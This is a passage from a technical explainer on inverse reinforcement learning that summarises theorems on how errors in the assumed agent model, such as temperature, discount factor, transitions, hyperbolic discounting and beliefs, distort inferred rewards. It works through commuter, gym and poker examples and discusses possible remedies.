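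Skalse and Abate (2024) give an approximate version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The first and third conditions now require R₁ and R₂ to be within distance ε of each other instead of equivalent. The distance is a form of STARC that runs from 0, for rewards that give the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rewards. If f passes, two rewards that lead the real agent to the same policy can differ by at most 2ε, because the algorithm's output must be within ε of both.

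### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The table covers the optimal agent, the entropy-regularised agent and the closely related *Boltzmann-rational* agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent applies a softmax to ordinary Q-values, so it doesn't value its own future randomness. Its *temperature* corresponds to λ. The theorem numbers are from Skalse and Abate.

| Error | Verdict | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
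| observer assumes an optimal agent, and the agent follows any other rule | no guarantee | 58 |
| wrong temperature, or wrong λ | order of all policies still correct | 57, 59 |
| observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, but the agent only takes the best actions most often | optimal policies correct, order of the others possibly wrong | 56, 57 |
| wrong discount factor, by any amount | no guarantee for any ε below 0.5 | 63, 74 |
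| wrong transition probabilities, by any amount | no guarantee for any ε below 0.5 | 62, 73 |
| small change in the observed policy, for any continuous model | no guarantee for any ε below 1 | 72 |

The optimality model fails because it distinguishes too little between rewards. An observer who sees all of an agent's optimal actions learns only which rewards share its optimal policies. Replacing a reward with an equivalent one therefore never changes the model's prediction, so no g that differs from f can pass the test. If the agent is only slightly noisy, an observer can avoid the problem by treating the most frequent action in each state as the best one.

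Assuming the wrong temperature does not change how the recovered reward ranks policies, because it only rescales the reward. This holds even if the error differs between reward functions. But the temperature must be the same in every state, so the result does not cover someone who acts more carefully at work than at home. The recovered reward also has the wrong scale, which matters if anyone adds a task reward to it.

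For the third row, suppose the commuter, whose rewards are 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for walking, takes the train on 50 per cent of days, the bus on 20 per cent and walks on the other 30 per cent. A Boltzmann model with λ = 1 returns rewards of about 0.92, 0 and 0.41. These estimates correctly rank the train first, but they rank walking above the bus, so in a train strike they would lead to recommending walking to someone who prefers the bus. The entropy-regularised agent does not belong in this row, because it may favour an action that keeps more options open over the best action.

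### How an error of 0.01 can reverse the answer

The row of four states shows how the seemingly extreme verdict on the discount factor comes about. Ada has the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) and γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes γ = 0.89. Suppose the algorithm returns her true reward with 1,000 added for every step that starts in state 1 and 890 subtracted for every step that ends there.

If she leaves state 1 at once, the extra terms give her 1,000. If she stays forever, they give her 110 per step, which is worth 110/0.11 = 1,000 at the assumed discount factor. The terms cancel, and the learned reward fits her behaviour perfectly. At her real discount factor, staying is worth 110/0.1 = 1,100. This advantage of 100 outweighs the 27.1 points she really loses by staying, so a robot using the learned reward with γ = 0.9 would keep her in state 1 forever.

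The extra terms are potential shaping for γ = 0.89, and the proof holds for any model whose predictions do not change under such shaping. Using γ = 0.89 for the robot as well does not restore the guarantee, because the person's own reward might contain large terms of this kind. Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through S'-redistribution, as in the earlier gamble with learned rewards of 530 and −520.

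Limiting the size of rewards does not restore the guarantee either, because rescaling rewards does not change the STARC distance. If every reward in this example were divided by 1,000, the learned reward would still fit Ada's behaviour and still keep the robot in state 1. The damage depends on the size of the extra terms relative to the rest of the reward. If they were a tenth as large, they would give staying an advantage of only 10, too little to outweigh the 27.1 points that Ada really loses.

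The last row of the table depends on very weak preferences instead. With λ = 1, an agent that values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and reversing the preference lowers this to 49.75 per cent. Exactly opposite rewards therefore produce nearly identical policies. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even among rewards of one fixed length.

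The theorems rule out guarantees that cover every possible reward, but they don't show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. An inferred reward may still be useful when the model of the agent is only roughly right. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The data also came from route choices, so this result is weak evidence about whether the reward would transfer to other kinds of decisions.

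### Agents whose preferences change over time

All the standard models assume exponential discounting, where each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Psychologists often find that people are better described by *hyperbolic discounting*, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate the consequences with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

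Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. After the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Every form of discounting except exponential can produce such reversals.

| Agent | How it decides | What it does |
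|---|---|---|
| resolute | keeps to its original plan | buys and exercises |
| naive | plans afresh at each step and expects to follow the new plan | buys, then goes home |
| sophisticated | predicts its own later choices | goes home at once |

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive agent. Buying and then going home can be optimal only if buying has a reward of at least 0, so every reward that fits implies that the person doesn't mind paying for nothing. With γ = 0.9, the observer would also have to reject the sophisticated agent's true reward, because under that reward the full plan would be worth 8.9.

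The difficulty remains even when the observer knows the discount function. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of these agents in environments that end after a limited number of steps. They prove that the behaviour of the naive and sophisticated versions leaves one free value per state in the reward, as the entropy-regularised agent's does. This freedom matters more here because a user may want to know what the person would do with consistent preferences. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the second step half the weight of the first. For any exponential discount factor γ other than 1/2, and in almost any environment, every reward then has another reward that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

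### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An agent's rule also includes its beliefs, and unusual beliefs can make its reward as hard to identify as they would be if the agent were a minimiser. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand would beat hers, and the cards make it unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants to win the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and trusts her reading of his behaviour. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is perfectly rational in both cases.

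Rawat and Rust describe how structural econometrics tries to recover from observed choices the reward, the discount factor and people's beliefs about how their actions will affect the world. The softmax model shows why this needs extra assumptions. The earlier formula for the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent's policy gives a reward for any discount factor and any beliefs about the next state, so choices in one environment can't rule out any discount factor or beliefs.

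Economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from observed outcomes and use the choices to estimate only the rest. Watching the same person in a second environment also helps if the reward stays the same, because the rewards calculated from the two policies must then agree for every state and action. A wrong discount factor will usually make that agreement impossible. Unknown beliefs are harder to test this way because they may change between environments.

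### Restricting what the agent might be like

One response to the negative theorems is to exclude the rewards they depend on. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the reward is non-zero for only one transition, because discounting then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But few real preferences are that simple, and any restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

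Amin and Singh's restriction to rewards on states is less severe, and their gamble algorithm tolerates both errors well. The expected reward from staying is the same at every later step, and so is the expected reward from gambling, so the discount factor cancels when the two are compared. With a fixed deadline, hyperbolic discounting wouldn't change the choice either.

If the agent's beliefs about probabilities are off by at most δ, the final estimate is also off by at most δ, plus the usual error from stopping the search early. This is because the agent switches at the gamble where the probability it believes equals the canonical reward. For example, if Ada always thinks the good outcome is five percentage points less likely than it is, the search would put states 2 and 3 at about 0.383 and 0.717 instead of 0.333 and 0.667.

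This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorems concern a single environment and rewards on transitions. It requires an experimenter who can build the gambles, and it doesn't help with an agent that minimises its reward, because the algorithm would return the opposite of the true reward.

### Learning the rule, and using other evidence

Tasks with known rewards can expose a minimiser. If a person plays a game for points, the observer knows the reward and can estimate the planner from the moves. A minimiser would lose on purpose. The observer then uses the estimated planner to infer the reward in tasks where it is unknown. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that this attempt met significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that the player cares only about the points and makes the same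 kinds of mistakes in other tasks, though someone who plays chess well may plan badly for retirement.

Another reply is to combine behaviour with other data, such as people's stated comparisons between outcomes. If a reward has to explain both what people do and what they say, an error in the model of one may show up as a conflict with the other. But interpreting what people say also requires a model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions changes how people assess their own values.

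They also consider looking inside the agent. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when that chance was high or low. This would settle which of the two rewards she has, if the variables in the code represent what their names suggest. For a human Alice, researchers would first have to work out which brain activity represents her chance of winning.
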